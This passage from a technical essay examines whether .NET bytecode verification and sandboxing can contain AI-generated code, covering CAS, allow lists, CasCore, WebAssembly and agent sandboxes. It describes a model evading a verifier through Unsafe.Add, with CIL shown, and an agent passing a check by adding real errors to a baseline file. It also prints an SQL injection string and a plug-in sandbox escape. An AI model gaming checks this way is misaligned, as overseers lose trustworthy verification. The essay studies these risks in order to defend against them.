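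The redesign could also improve the check on bytecode, because the compiler stores the new marks in each library's metadata, where a load-time checker can read them. Besides applying the usual verification rules, the checker could reject every direct call to a method marked `unsafe`, including calls in CIL that the C# compiler did not produce. Code could still get around this check by using reflection or by calling old packages that lack the marks. ILVerify's published description mentions only checking against ECMA-335, which does not cover these marks.

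## Type safety and authority: what verified code can still do to files, networks and processes

The following method takes a String and returns nothing. It deletes a folder and everything in it, and it passes verification:

```
ldarg.0        // the folder's path
ldc.i4.1       // true: delete the contents too
call void Directory::Delete(string, bool)
ret
```

| Instruction | Stack state afterwards | Why the verifier accepts it |
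|---|---|---|
| `ldarg.0` | String | the signature declares a String argument |
| `ldc.i4.1` | String, int32 | two items are within the declared maximum |
| `call` | empty | the String matches, an int32 may stand in for a bool, and `Delete` is a public method |
| `ret` | (end) | the method returns nothing and the stack is empty |

A method that calls `Directory.Delete` can pass verification because it needs no pointer, cast or native declaration of its own. `Directory.Delete` eventually runs native code, but the verifier doesn't follow calls. Microsoft's redesign of `unsafe` doesn't change this, because deleting a folder breaks no rule about memory. If an agent collecting totals from forty spreadsheets passes the wrong path to `Directory.Delete`, it can delete the spreadsheets without causing a type error.

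### Authority

A program's *authority* is what it can do to files, networks, processes and other resources. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program has the authority of the user who starts it, so it can delete whatever that user can delete.

Limiting authority inside a shared process requires type safety. Suppose a host gives a plug-in an `InputFolder` object. The object's `Read` method opens files in one folder, and a private field holds the folder's path. Verifiable code can call `Read` but cannot access the field. Without the type rules, the plug-in could define its own class with a public string field in the same position, treat the object as an instance of that class, and replace the path with any other.

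*Deconstructing Process Isolation*, by Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues, states that a verifiably safe program can access only data that it allocated or was passed, and that it cannot construct a reference. A reference can therefore work as a permission. If the host never passes a particular `InputFolder` to a plug-in, the plug-in can't use it.

In .NET, type safety does little to restrict file access, because `File.OpenRead` takes a path as a string and any program can make a string. The type rules stop a plug-in from forging a file object, but the plug-in can get a real one by calling the library. Something besides the verifier has to control those library calls.

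### Code Access Security

The .NET Framework controlled access to files, networks and processes with Code Access Security (CAS), which attached permissions to assemblies. One assembly might have permission to read files, another to open network connections. An assembly with only some of the permissions had partial trust. The smallest useful set of permissions, according to Microsoft's *How to: Run Partially Trusted Code in a Sandbox*, contains only the permission to execute.

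Microsoft gives the example of a downloaded library whose method `IsFibonacci` should report whether a number belongs to the Fibonacci sequence, but instead tries to read a file from the user's disk. The method breaks no type rule, but in an application domain that grants only permission to execute, the attempt throws a `SecurityException`.

The check happens inside the library method that reaches the resource. The constructor of `FileStream`, for instance, demands file permission before it opens anything. As Albahari explains, a demand applies to every caller up the call stack, which is the chain of methods that have started and not yet returned. (This stack is separate from the evaluation stack.) Suppose a plug-in calls a host's method `Report.Save`, which opens a file:

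| Method, newest first | Assembly | File permission? |
|---|---|---|
| `FileStream` constructor, which makes the demand | core library | yes |
| `Report.Save` | host | yes |
| `OnClick` | plug-in | no |

The runtime walks down this list, finds that the plug-in lacks the permission, and throws an exception. If it checked only the immediate caller, the plug-in could have any trusted library open files on its behalf. Let $G(A)$ be the set of permissions granted to assembly $A$, and let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the assemblies of the calling methods, newest first. A demand for permission $p$ succeeds only if

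$$p \in G(A_1) \cap G(A_2) \cap \dots \cap G(A_n).$$

Sometimes a trusted method needs to do something its caller is not allowed to do. For example, a host might let every plug-in write to one log file. The logging method can *assert* its own file permission. This ends the stack walk at that method, so the runtime does not check its callers. The method's programmer must ensure that plug-ins cannot abuse it, for example by choosing the name of the log file.

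The stack walk also doesn't check code that has already returned, even if that code influenced the operation. If a plug-in returns a file name and the host later deletes that file, the plug-in is no longer on the stack when the demand occurs.

CAS could not work without verification, because unverified code can overwrite the memory where the runtime records permissions. Microsoft's *Dangerous Permissions and Policy Administration* lists the permission to skip verification among those that can let code get around the security system, with the comment "Without verification, the code can do anything." The list also includes permissions to call native code and to access private members by reflection.

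### Why Microsoft gave up on partial trust

Microsoft no longer supports Code Access Security (CAS) as a security boundary. It advises against running code of unknown origin without other protection, and it will not issue patches for exploits that let code escape from the CAS sandbox. .NET Core and its successors do not have CAS.

According to Microsoft's guidance for developers moving to .NET Core, the company stopped treating Code Access Security (CAS) as a security boundary mainly because the Framework and its runtime offered too many ways for code to gain privileges it should not have. Microsoft also found that CAS complicated the runtime and could slow down programs that didn't use it. It now recommends operating system boundaries, such as virtual machines, containers and separate user accounts.

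Microsoft warns, for example, that a host and its sandboxed plug-in must not share an application folder, because the plug-in could then escape the sandbox. The plug-in can throw an exception of a class that it defines itself. The host loads that class with full trust to handle the exception, which puts the plug-in's code outside the sandbox. No step breaks a type rule, and a programmer who wrote an ordinary `catch` would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

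SQL Server, Microsoft's database system, had relied on CAS to let databases run .NET code. Whoever registered an assembly chose one of three permission sets for it:

| Permission set | Access outside the database | Must the code be verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | none | yes |
| EXTERNAL_ACCESS | files, network, registry and similar | yes |
| UNSAFE | unrestricted, including native calls | no |

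SQL Server's SAFE permission set combined a type check with a limit on authority, and generated code needs both. But Microsoft now warns that a SAFE assembly might be able to reach outside resources, call native code and acquire system administrator privileges. SQL Server 2017 introduced `clr strict security`, a setting that is on by default and makes the server treat SAFE and EXTERNAL_ACCESS assemblies as if they were UNSAFE.

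*SQLCLR vs. SQL Server 2017, Part 2* (SQL Quantum Leap, 2017) explains that even a SAFE assembly now needs a signature, and that a login based on that signature must already hold the UNSAFE ASSEMBLY permission. Administrators must therefore decide whether to trust the signer. For an assembly written by a model, trusting the signer is a poor substitute for checking the code, because the signature identifies whoever submitted it, and that person may never have read it.

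SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared documents and internal websites, is a similar case. It ran user-written "sandboxed solutions" in a separate process with a limited selection of .NET assemblies, and Microsoft's *Available and Unavailable .NET Assemblies from Sandboxed Solutions in SharePoint 2010* contains the same kind of warning against code of unknown origin.

### Verification with an allow list

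A simpler way to limit authority is to give the loaded code fewer methods to call. An *allow list* names the types and methods that the code may use, and the loader or runtime blocks everything else. If `Directory.Delete` isn't on the list, the code's call to it is blocked regardless of which methods are on the call stack.

The developers of Mono built such a sandbox for Moonlight, an open-source version of Microsoft's discontinued browser plug-in Silverlight. Untrusted code could not use pointer instructions and could call only library methods that the developers had marked as secure. It could not call `File.Open` directly and had to use a gateway method that opened files in a storage area reserved for untrusted code.

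Mono's developers also warn that the sandbox is secure only when all its parts are complete, and that it is useless without bytecode verification. Unverified code could use pointer arithmetic to reach a forbidden method or change the host's data. The sandbox also needs the list that restricts which methods code can call, because verified code could otherwise call `Directory.Delete`.

### CasCore

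Dwyer, who wrote JitIlVerification, has also written a library that adds an allow list for current .NET. CasCore is meant mainly for games that download modifications ("mods") made by players. A host sets it up in a few lines:

```csharp
var policy = new CasPolicyBuilder()
    .WithDefaultSandbox()
    .Allow(new TypeBinding(typeof(DrawingTools), Accessibility.Public))
    .Build();

var loader = new CasAssemblyLoader(policy);
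loader.LoadFromAssemblyPath("plugin.dll");
```

Here the plug-in may use the default part of the standard library and the public members of the host's (invented) class `DrawingTools`. CasCore rewrites the assembly as it loads, in three ways:

1. It adds guard instructions to each method, as JitIlVerification does. They run a fork (a modified copy) of ILVerify on the method's CIL.
2. It inserts a permission check before every call to a method outside the plug-in and every access to an outside field. It also checks the creation of delegates, because a plug-in could otherwise wrap a forbidden method in a delegate and call that.
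3. It replaces calls to reflection methods, such as `MethodInfo.Invoke`, with calls to substitutes that check the target against the list first.

The third step handles the plug-in that builds the name "ReadByte" at run time, because the substitute for `Invoke` receives the method itself and can look it up.

The JIT compiler removes a permission check when the member is on the list and the call can lead to only one method, so most of the checks add no work at run time. Checks on virtual calls have to stay because the method that runs depends on the exact type of the object. For example, a call to `Stream.Write` may write to memory or to a file.

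The default list allows as much of the standard library as possible, but leaves out the class `Unsafe` and other routes to undefined behaviour, everything that reaches files, the network, processes or pipes, and everything that loads new code without verification. One version of Newtonsoft.Json, a popular library for reading and writing JSON, runs under this list, which suggests that much ordinary code would too.

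There is less evidence that the sandbox is secure. In CasCore's own tests, attempts to corrupt memory or reach the file system fail, but the tests cover only attacks that someone has thought of. A copy of CasCore in the CitizenFX repository lists two rules missing from Dwyer's documentation page: reflection may not run a constructor on an existing object or change a read-only field. A host that keeps a folder's path in a read-only field depends on the second rule, even if the field's class is on the allow list.

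### Two game platforms

RobustToolbox, the engine of Space Station 14, checks the entire assembly before loading any of it, because a hostile game server could otherwise attack every player who joins. The engine runs ILVerify on the assembly and checks each outside type and member the code references against a list in `Sandbox.yml`. It also rejects native declarations and types with overlapping fields. `Sandbox.yml` also lists some ILVerify errors that the engine ignores, because false alarms would otherwise block harmless games.

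s&box, a platform from the company Facepunch on which users publish their own games, has changed its method several times. In an earlier design, which S&box Wiki's *Code Accesslist* describes, the platform scanned each compiled assembly and refused to load it if it used anything outside the list. The scan kept out `Process.Start` (which launches other programs), native declarations and reflection.

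Facepunch also let developers upload compiled assemblies, which each player's machine then verified, but it later dropped this approach. According to s&box's *Update 26.06.10* (2026), malicious changes to the CIL had made it "untenable", and "ILVerify is very unreliable". Facepunch doesn't describe the attacks, so it is unclear whether the fault lay in ILVerify's rules, its code or the way s&box used it. Still, a plug-in host facing real attackers found the bytecode check too weak to rely on.

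Facepunch then distributed source code, and each player's machine compiled it. A C# file can't contain hand-written CIL, so this removed the malicious CIL. But players waited between 5 and 60 seconds every time they started a game, and anyone could read a game's complete source. Since June 2026, Facepunch has compiled games on its own servers and sent players the result. s&box's *26.11.10* (2026) reports that a single analyser now checks access during compilation, and that players' machines verify a game's assemblies while downloading them.

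An operator who compiles an agent's source code could likewise apply an allow list during compilation.

### What it takes to maintain the list

s&box's *Api Whitelist* (2025) gives an idea of the work involved. The list blocks most of .NET's ordinary file routines, so Facepunch had to write its own file system interface as a replacement. Developers who find a harmless method blocked can ask for it on a public issue tracker, and someone at Facepunch reviews the request. Ways around the list count as security vulnerabilities, which finders have to report privately. Code for the editor is exempt, and so are standalone games that opt out, but a game cannot go on the platform while its list is off.

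Not every host can afford this. In *Running untrusted code (video game modding)*, a discussion among C# developers, one participant recommends Unbreakable, a checker that blocks every method by default. The same participant warns that the game's developer would have to write the list, and that Unity, a widely used game engine, has an "astronomically huge API surface". (An API is the set of types and methods that a library offers to other programs.)

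Mistakenly including a dangerous method in the list is also harder to notice than leaving out a harmless one. The omission produces an error message that somebody complains about, while the dangerous method causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

The danger may be hard to see. Newtonsoft.Json has an option to create objects of whatever types the JSON text names. If a host loads the library through CasCore along with the plug-in, the library's reflection calls go through the substitutes too. If the host instead puts its own copy on the allow list, that copy uses reflection with the host's full authority, and the plug-in can use it to create objects of forbidden types. A CAS stack walk could have caught some of these cases, because a later demand for file permission would have checked the callers, including the plug-in. An allow list checks only the plug-in's call into the host,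 so every method on the list must be safe with any arguments.

A list of methods is also too coarse for some jobs. The spreadsheet program has to read files, but only forty of them. Putting `File.OpenRead` on the list would open the whole disk. The host can offer a gateway instead:

```csharp
public static Stream OpenInput(string name)
{
    if (name != Path.GetFileName(name))
        throw new ArgumentException("Expected a plain file name");
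    return File.OpenRead(Path.Combine(inputFolder, name));
}
```

`Path.GetFileName` removes any folders from a path, so `totals.xlsx` passes the test and `../passwords.txt` does not. The gateway opens files only for reading, which protects the originals. However, it is now part of the trusted base, and a link inside the input folder can still lead it to a file somewhere else.

An allow list doesn't limit time or memory either. A method whose only instruction is a branch to itself passes verification, calls nothing and never ends. Current .NET has no dependable way to abort a thread from outside, so the host may have to shut down its whole process and lose the user's unsaved drawing. Unlimited recursion is worse, because a stack overflow ends a .NET process immediately.

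### Singularity: no authority by default

Microsoft Research showed in the 2000s that bytecode verification can achieve much more in a system built on a different rule. *Singularity*, by Hunt and Larus, describes an experimental operating system, begun in 2003, that received its programs as CIL and verified them. In its simplest form, the kernel and all programs shared one address space, and type safety kept them apart instead of the processor's memory protection.

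A new Singularity process could only change its own state and start or stop child processes. To read a file, it needed one end of a communication channel to the file system, even if it knew the file's path. It either had that endpoint from the start, because its manifest specified it, or received it in a message from another process. Such an endpoint is a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives access to it.

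This closes the gap that `File.OpenRead` leaves in .NET and lets a tool check a program's authority before execution. In Hunt and Larus's example, a tool can conclude that a plug-in cannot take part in a network attack because it contains no code for the network channel's protocol. The same conclusion would be unsafe for ordinary .NET code, because reflection might find a network routine at run time. Singularity processes could not load or generate code after starting, and programmers had only a restricted form of reflection at compile time.

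A plug-in ran in its own process, with its own heap and garbage collector. Processes never shared objects. They passed data in messages, and the sender lost access to whatever it sent. This would be expensive on a conventional system, but software isolation made it cheap. Hunt and Larus measured these costs in processor cycles on the same machine:

| Operation | Singularity | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
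| Call to the operating system | 80 | 437 | 627 |
| Message to another process and back | 1,040 | 5,800 | 6,340 |
| Creating a process | 388,000 | 719,000 | 5,380,000 |

Some of the difference comes from Singularity being a small research system. Aiken and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding hardware protection to Singularity itself. The hardware protection slowed their benchmarks by up to 25–33%, while the run-time checks of software isolation added less than 5% overhead.

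Singularity's designers still recommended hardware protection as a second layer. Software isolation depends on an optimising compiler and on a garbage collector written in unsafe code, and hardware can catch some of the errors in both. Singularity remained a research project, and .NET did not adopt its rule. To imitate it, a host needs an allow list that contains only gateways.

### WebAssembly imports

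WebAssembly, a bytecode format first developed for web browsers, follows a similar rule and is in wide use. Its instructions can do arithmetic, call functions and access the module's own memory, but none of them opens a file or a network connection. (A module is WebAssembly's counterpart to an assembly.) For anything else, the module has to *import* a function from the host:

```
(import "host" "read_sheet" (func (param i32) (result i32)))
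(import "host" "write_total" (func (param i32 i32)))
```

The host supplies a function for each import when it sets up the module. If any is missing, the module doesn't start. A module with only these two imports has no instruction that deletes a folder, and it can't look up other host functions by name. The import list therefore shows every host function the module can call from the start, and a person can read it in seconds.

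Like the CLI's verifier, a WebAssembly engine type-checks the evaluation stack before it runs any code, but the WebAssembly standard makes this check compulsory. A module usually has one large block of bytes as its memory, and the engine keeps every memory access inside that block. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overrun an array and corrupt its own data, which CIL verification would prevent, but it cannot reach the host's memory.

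The host's functions remain part of the trusted base. If `read_sheet` accepts any path, the module can read any file. WASI, a standard set of imports for files and similar services, restricts access in much the same way as Singularity did. The host opens certain folders in advance, and the module can reach only what is inside them.

.NET code can also run this way, because Microsoft supplies a version of the .NET runtime compiled to WebAssembly. The lack of a verifier then matters less to the host, because the WebAssembly engine confines the damage even though bad CIL may corrupt the .NET runtime inside the module. The code runs more slowly, and the download is larger because the module has to include the runtime.

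### Where agents run generated code

Most products that run generated code isolate a whole process or machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program must exploit a fault in the software that simulates the computer to escape. E2B, which rents sandboxes for agents, uses small virtual machines. Containers start faster and use less memory, but they share the host's operating system kernel, and a fault in the kernel can let a program out. WebAssembly suits narrower jobs. Pyodide, for example, is a version of Python that runs inside a WebAssembly engine.

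These boundaries apply to programs in any language, while a CIL verifier can check only CIL. An agent fixing a bug may use a shell, a package manager and a Python script within a minute, none of which contains CIL.

OpenAI had a related problem when it brought Codex, its coding agent, to Windows. Windows offers AppContainer, which limits a program to resources that it declares in advance. OpenAI liked that the operating system enforces this limit, but AppContainer suits programs whose needs are known beforehand, and Codex does open-ended work. OpenAI also considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, and Windows' integrity labels, which stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. None fully met its requirements, so it built its own sandbox.

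Like AppContainer, a fixed allow list works badly for an agent whose next task nobody knows yet. It works for a drawing plug-in because the host's maker can predict what the plug-in will need.

What is inside the boundary also matters. The developer Simon Willison worked with the research lab Prime Radiant on what Willison (2026) calls external sandboxes, in which the generated code runs inside the sandbox and the agent stays outside. The aim is to prevent damage from a model's mistakes and from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The agent's passwords and access keys can then be kept where the generated code cannot read them.

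A virtual machine does not protect files that it can change. If the user shares the real spreadsheet folder with it, the four instructions at the start of this section can delete that folder. If the user instead copies the forty files in, leaves the network off and takes out only the finished table, the worst result is a wrong table and a ruined set of copies.

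## Independence from the author: whether it matters that a model wrote the code

If a person and a model each write the method `Add`, both versions compile to the same four bytes, 02 03 58 2A in hexadecimal. The verifier uses the metadata to simulate those bytes with types in place of values. This procedure doesn't depend on who wrote the C#, so the verifier accepts both versions or rejects both.

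This suggests a short argument for using the check on generated code:

1. Every program that the verifier accepts is memory-safe.
2. The verifier uses no information about who or what produced the program.
3. So every model-written program that it accepts is memory-safe.

The conclusion follows from premise 1 alone, because "every program" includes programs written by models. Premise 2 still matters because a check that is more lenient toward programs from trusted sources can make premise 1 false. The .NET Framework, for example, let fully trusted assemblies skip verification, so an assembly could run without having been shown to be safe.

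The idea of checking code without relying on its origin is older than .NET. Yellin's *Low Level Security in Java* describes HotJava, an early web browser that downloaded compiled Java programs and couldn't tell whether they came from a trustworthy compiler or an attacker. Java's verifier was therefore independent of the compiler and was meant to accept any bytecode that satisfied its rules, even bytecode the compiler could never generate. The file format could also hold machine-code versions of a method. HotJava had no way to verify these, so it went by their origin and ignored any that came from the network.

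Gordon and colleagues considered the same situation for .NET and defined untrusted code as code whose author nobody can authenticate. Authentication wouldn't help much with generated code, because confirming which model wrote a plug-in doesn't establish whether that plug-in is safe.

Independence also means that an author's reliability does not affect the result of verification. Ecma International notes that a compiler's output may be known to be memory-safe and still not be verifiable. Likewise, code from a model that has never made a pointer error may not be verifiable.

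### What still depends on the author

The rate of false rejections depends on the author, even if the guarantee does not. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, describes three sets of programs that a good verifier has to keep in this order:

$$\text{compiled} \subseteq \text{accepted} \subseteq \text{acceptable}$$

The second inclusion is soundness, meaning that every program the verifier accepts is "acceptable", or type-safe. The first means the verifier accepts whatever correct compilers produce from legal source code. Coglio calls the set of compiled programs a moving target, because future compilers may translate the same source differently. The first inclusion is also weaker in .NET than in Java. Microsoft warns that some compilers produce verifiable code only if the programmer avoids certain constructs.

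A model that writes CIL directly may break verification rules that have little to do with safety. For example, Coglio points out that type safety does not require the stack to have the same depth on every path to an instruction. Requiring the same depth helps a JIT compiler keep stack items in fixed processor registers. If the model writes C# instead, the compiler will normally produce CIL that follows such rules.

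The evidence for premise 1 also depends on who wrote the code. Unlike a soundness proof, which covers every program, practical experience with a verifier covers only the programs people have given it. The projects NuGet lists as using ILVerify are mostly compilers and similar tools, so their experience is weak evidence about strange CIL that no compiler would emit. Maliciously altered CIL caused trouble for s&box. A host that accepts finished assemblies from models should therefore rely less on ILVerify's record than a compiler team can.

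### Languages that never become CIL

An argument about every CIL program is of little use if models write something else. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models programming tasks without naming a language. The models used Python for 90–97% of the benchmark tasks. C# was rare, and GPT-4o-mini, for instance, used it for 0.5%. The researchers also described five kinds of project for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, and Python was still the most common language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. (Don Syme, who worked on Microsoft's verifier, is one of the study's authors.)

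These models date from 2024 or earlier, and professional developers usually name a language or work in a project that already has one. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22–29% had adopted one. Among the established languages, C# had one of the highest shares of agent-assisted commits (saved sets of changes), ahead of Python, Java and JavaScript. The counts miss agents whose users switch off the traces, but they show that models write a good deal of C# when a project calls for it.

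**C#** normally compiles to CIL, so the check applies. If the developer instead publishes the program as machine code, which .NET also supports, the check has to come before the CIL is translated.

F#, Microsoft's functional language for .NET, also compiles to CIL, but a strict host would have trouble accepting it. According to the developer guide in the dotnet/fsharp repository, the project compares ILVerify's errors with stored lists of known errors, called baselines. Some of these baselines are for FSharp.Core, the library that F# programs normally depend on. A host that wants F# plug-ins therefore has to trust that library without a clean verification result, as it already trusts .NET's own libraries.

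Python usually runs on an interpreter with its own bytecode, to which a CIL check does not apply. IronPython, a version for .NET whose latest release dates from December 2024, translates Python into CIL dynamically, according to the podcast Talk Python. There is therefore normally no finished assembly for ILVerify to check before the program starts. IronPython is also a poor substitute for ordinary Python. The release notes in *IronPython 3* give its baseline as Python 3.4, a version from 2014, and Talk Python says that its support for extension modules written in C has lagged behind. NumPy, a library for numerical work, is such a module, and models use it often. When Twist and colleagues told models to use an external library, NumPy appeared in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not need it.

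**JavaScript** engines in browsers and servers start from source text and do not use CIL either. However, TypeScript, which adds declared types to JavaScript, can be compiled directly to CIL. NuGet's *SharpTS 1.0.12* describes a compiler that does this, and the project's GitHub page lists a `--verify` option that checks the result. The tool is still niche, with 298 downloads of the August 2026 version.

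Python and JavaScript programs lose less from this than it may seem. Their interpreters check types while the program runs, so ordinary code in either language cannot use a number as an object reference. They lack an advance check, but not memory safety as such. (Python's `ctypes` library, which can read raw addresses, is an exception, much like `Marshal` in .NET.)

The objection matters most when an unattended agent writes a throwaway script, because the agent will probably choose Python by default. It matters less for a .NET plug-in host, which already requires CIL, or for a pull request, where the project has already chosen the language. The agent's operator can tell it to use C#, and since .NET 10 a small C# program can be a single file with no separate project file. But the operator has to enforce that instruction, because an agent that can still run Python may rewrite a rejected C#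 program as a Python script that nothing verifies.

### What a second check adds after the compiler

For code that does become CIL, load-time verification is still useful even though the C# compiler has already checked the types in the source code. The check has to protect whoever runs the assembly, and what they run may not be exactly what the compiler checked.

Many programs change CIL after compilation. The monitoring software company Dynatrace has an agent (a background program, not an AI model) that rewrites the CIL of its customers' .NET programs while they run. Its developers found that the agent could emit invalid CIL, that only extensive testing revealed such bugs, and that even those tests missed some subtle effects. This led them to ILVerify, then an early prototype. An attacker can also alter a good file after compilation. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute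 warns in its Java coding rules that users often assume files from a trustworthy source are properly formed.

| How the operator got the assembly | What the compiler's check establishes | What ILVerify adds |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled the source code and changed nothing afterwards | nearly all of type safety | detection of compiler faults, and some false alarms |
| Compiled it, then ran a tool that rewrites CIL | the types before rewriting | a check of the code that will run |
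| Downloaded a finished file | whatever the supplier's compiler and honesty are worth | a type check that the operator controls |
| Had a model or a tool write CIL directly | nothing, since no C# compiler took part | the first check of the types |

The first row is the usual case for a pull request, and the second check adds almost nothing in that case. The C# compiler's developers already run ILVerify on its output in their tests, so they should catch most faults of this kind before anyone else sees them. A team that compiles everything itself could reasonably leave ILVerify out and put the effort into a better test suite.

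The case in the third row is more common than it sounds, because an agent that adds a package to a project brings in an assembly that somebody else compiled. The project's compiler reads the package's metadata to check calls to it, but does not check the method bodies. A bytecode verifier can check them if the operator runs it on the packages as well as on the agent's own code.

Correctly compiled code can also become outdated. Yellin gives the example of a class `PurchaseStockOptions`, compiled as a subclass of `TradingClass`. If `TradingClass` later changes, methods that the subclass relies on may have been removed, made private or given different arguments. The same can happen to a plug-in that a model compiled against last year's version of a drawing program. Ecma International's standard lets a runtime detect a missing method as early as installation or as late as the first execution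 of the instruction that needs it. If the host runs ILVerify against its current libraries, it can detect the mismatch before the plug-in runs.

Verifying a file checks only the CIL already in it. A C# program can pass verification and then generate new methods while it runs, using the `System.Reflection.Emit` library. The host has to keep that library off its allow list or verify each new method when it appears.

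### Trying until the check passes

A model can submit a program, read the rejection, change a few lines and resubmit, hundreds of times if necessary. This would be alarming with many kinds of check. If a reviewer misses one bad program in ten, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 20 bad programs gets through is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$.

Unlike this reviewer, a sound verifier accepts only memory-safe programs. Let $V$ again be the set of programs it accepts and $S$ the set of memory-safe ones, and suppose the model submits $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on until the verifier accepts some $p_k$. Then $p_k \in V$, and since $V \subseteq S$, $p_k$ is memory-safe. This holds for any $k$, whether or not the model learned from the rejections or was trying to get an unsafe program through.

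Real verifiers may have holes, which are programs in $V$ but not in $S$. If each attempt has a chance $h$ of landing in a hole, the chance of at least one such program in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

If $h$ is one in a million (an invented figure), a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding a hole, and three million have about a 95% chance. The formula assumes blind, independent attempts. An attacker who studies the verifier's source code will find holes far more often, and an honest agent that writes C# will find them far less often, because compiler output rarely triggers one.

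Limiting the number of attempts helps only against the operator's own agent, because anyone can install the command-line version of ILVerify from NuGet. Someone writing a hostile plug-in can make three million attempts on their own machine and send the host only the last one. AI has made such searches much easier, which probably explains much of the 2026 jump in vulnerability reports to Microsoft.

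Holes can also come from the written rules. Coglio found that the official prose description of Java's verifier was unclear or inadequate in several places, and warned that misreading it could lead to an insecure implementation. If a rule itself is wrong, every verifier that follows it has the same hole, whereas a bug in one verifier affects only that verifier's users.

Repeated attempts can also lead a model, without any bad intent, to something the rules leave to the trusted libraries. Take the earlier method that moved a pointer 4,000 bytes past the start of a two-element array. The verifier rejects it because of the `add`. A model that wants to keep its approach can replace the `add` with a library call:

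```
ldc.i4.2
newarr int32       // a new array of two integers
ldc.i4.0
ldelema int32      // push a pointer to the first element
ldc.i4 1000
call !!0& Unsafe::Add<int32>(!!0&, int32)
ldind.i4           // read the int32 it points to
ret
```

This version reads the same memory as the rejected one, since a thousand four-byte elements take up 4,000 bytes, but a checker that allows calls returning managed pointers accepts it. If a model is allowed to retry, the allow list needs to be in place from the first attempt and to exclude `Unsafe` and `Marshal`, because each rejection makes such a substitute more likely.

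### Repair from error messages

Retrying is also useful because most rejected programs come from authors who would be glad to fix them. Robbes and colleagues describe how a coding agent typically uses the compiler's error messages to edit code until it compiles, then continues until the tests pass. A verifier can be another tool in this loop. Their study shows that agents use such feedback, but it measures adoption, not how many attempts a repair takes or how often it succeeds.

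For a type error, ILVerify reports the method, the instruction's byte offset, the type it found and the type it expected. That is enough for a model that wrote the CIL itself. If the model wrote C#, a person or tool has to translate the offset back into a line of source code. The metadata defined by Ecma International does not contain that mapping, which is usually in a separate debugging file. The offsets also change whenever code above them changes, which is why the F# project's comparison falls back on ignoring them.

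Even a precise error message doesn't determine the right repair. The method discussed earlier declares a String result but returns an array when a flag is false. The model could insert a cast, declare the result as an Object, or return a string in both cases. All three pass the type check, provided the callers fit the new declaration. The cast is the smallest change and probably the worst, because the method then throws an exception every time the flag is false. Running tests after the type check, as Robbes and colleagues describe, can expose a bad repair.

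False alarms are harder for a model to deal with, because the message looks the same but the program contains no error. Agents already handle such failures in at least one large project, the F# repository. Its instructions for AI agents, reproduced in SkillsMP's *ilverify-failure*, cover cases where a change in the compiled CIL makes the baseline comparison fail. Often the compiler's output has changed harmlessly, and the legitimate fix is to update the baseline. But an agent that may edit the baseline can also pass the check by adding a real error to it instead of repairing the code, so a team that uses baselines should have a person approve every new entry.

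Coglio describes a trade-off between a simple verifier and one that accepts as much code as possible, and notes that the second kind is more prone to errors that attackers can exploit. There was a good case for accepting more code when people wrote it, because every false rejection took up a programmer's time. If a model can rewrite a rejected method in seconds, a host can reasonably use a stricter and simpler verifier, such as one that rejects every method that returns a managed pointer. That rule would also have stopped the call to `Unsafe.Add`, as the 2012 standard does.

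## Which faults in generated code a type check catches, and which it misses

If a model rewrites its program until the verifier accepts it, the rewriting removes only the faults the verifier can detect. The table lists ten kinds of fault found in generated code and shows what would stop each one in a C# project.

| Fault | C# compiler | CIL verifier | If nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An integer used as an object reference | rejects | rejects | memory corruption |
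| An index outside the array | accepts | accepts | exception |
| Use of a null reference | warns at most | accepts | exception |
| A call to a method that does not exist | rejects | rejects | exception |
| An invented package | the build fails, unless somebody has registered the name | the same | a stranger's code runs |
| Injection | accepts | accepts | an attacker's commands run |
| Missing access control | accepts | accepts | users see each other's data |
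| A password in the source code | accepts | accepts | readers of the code can log in |
| A wrong result | accepts | accepts | a wrong result |
| An endless loop | accepts | accepts | the program hangs |

The compiler and the verifier agree in almost every row because both work from types. They differ on null references. The compiler can warn when a variable that may be null reaches code that needs an object, and a team can turn these warnings into errors. The verifier can't repeat this check because CIL has no separate type for references that are never null. Neither catches a missing method if the programmer uses the C# keyword `dynamic`, which postpones the search for the method until run time.

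### An SQL injection that verifies

Programs send queries to databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text that the database executes as part of a query. This method allows it:

```csharp
static SqlCommand FindCustomer(SqlConnection db, string name)
{
    return new SqlCommand(
        "SELECT * FROM Customers WHERE Name = '" + name + "'", db);
}
```

A user who types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the query returns every customer. The method compiles to seven instructions. The comments give the stack state after each one:

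```
ldstr "SELECT * FROM Customers WHERE Name = '"       // String
ldarg.1                                              // String, String
ldstr "'"                                            // String, String, String
call string String::Concat(string, string, string)   // String
ldarg.0                                              // String, SqlConnection
newobj instance void SqlCommand::.ctor(string, SqlConnection)   // SqlCommand
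ret                                                  // (empty)
```

Every operand has the required type, so the verifier accepts the method. The usual repair keeps the query text constant and sends the name separately:

```csharp
var command = new SqlCommand(
    "SELECT * FROM Customers WHERE Name = @name", db);
command.Parameters.AddWithValue("@name", name);
```

The database now treats whatever the user typed as a name. But both versions pass a String and a SqlConnection to the same constructor, so the verifier finds the same types there. Whether the code is open to injection depends on where the characters in the string came from, and a stack state doesn't record that. Static analysers that look for injection have to follow data from where user input enters a program to where it becomes part of a query.

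A type check also misses hard-coded secrets and missing access checks, for similar reasons. A password in the source code is a String like any other. A method that doesn't check whether the user may see an invoice has fewer instructions than one that does, but its types can still be correct.

### Weaknesses in generated web applications

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) measured how often such faults occur. They gave 11 models 392 tasks, each to write the server side of one of 28 web applications in one of 14 frameworks. They ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it with exploits written by security experts. About half of the programs that worked were open to at least one attack. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote a working program that withstood every attack in 35% of the tasks. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but the exploits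 may have missed vulnerabilities in the programs that withstood them.
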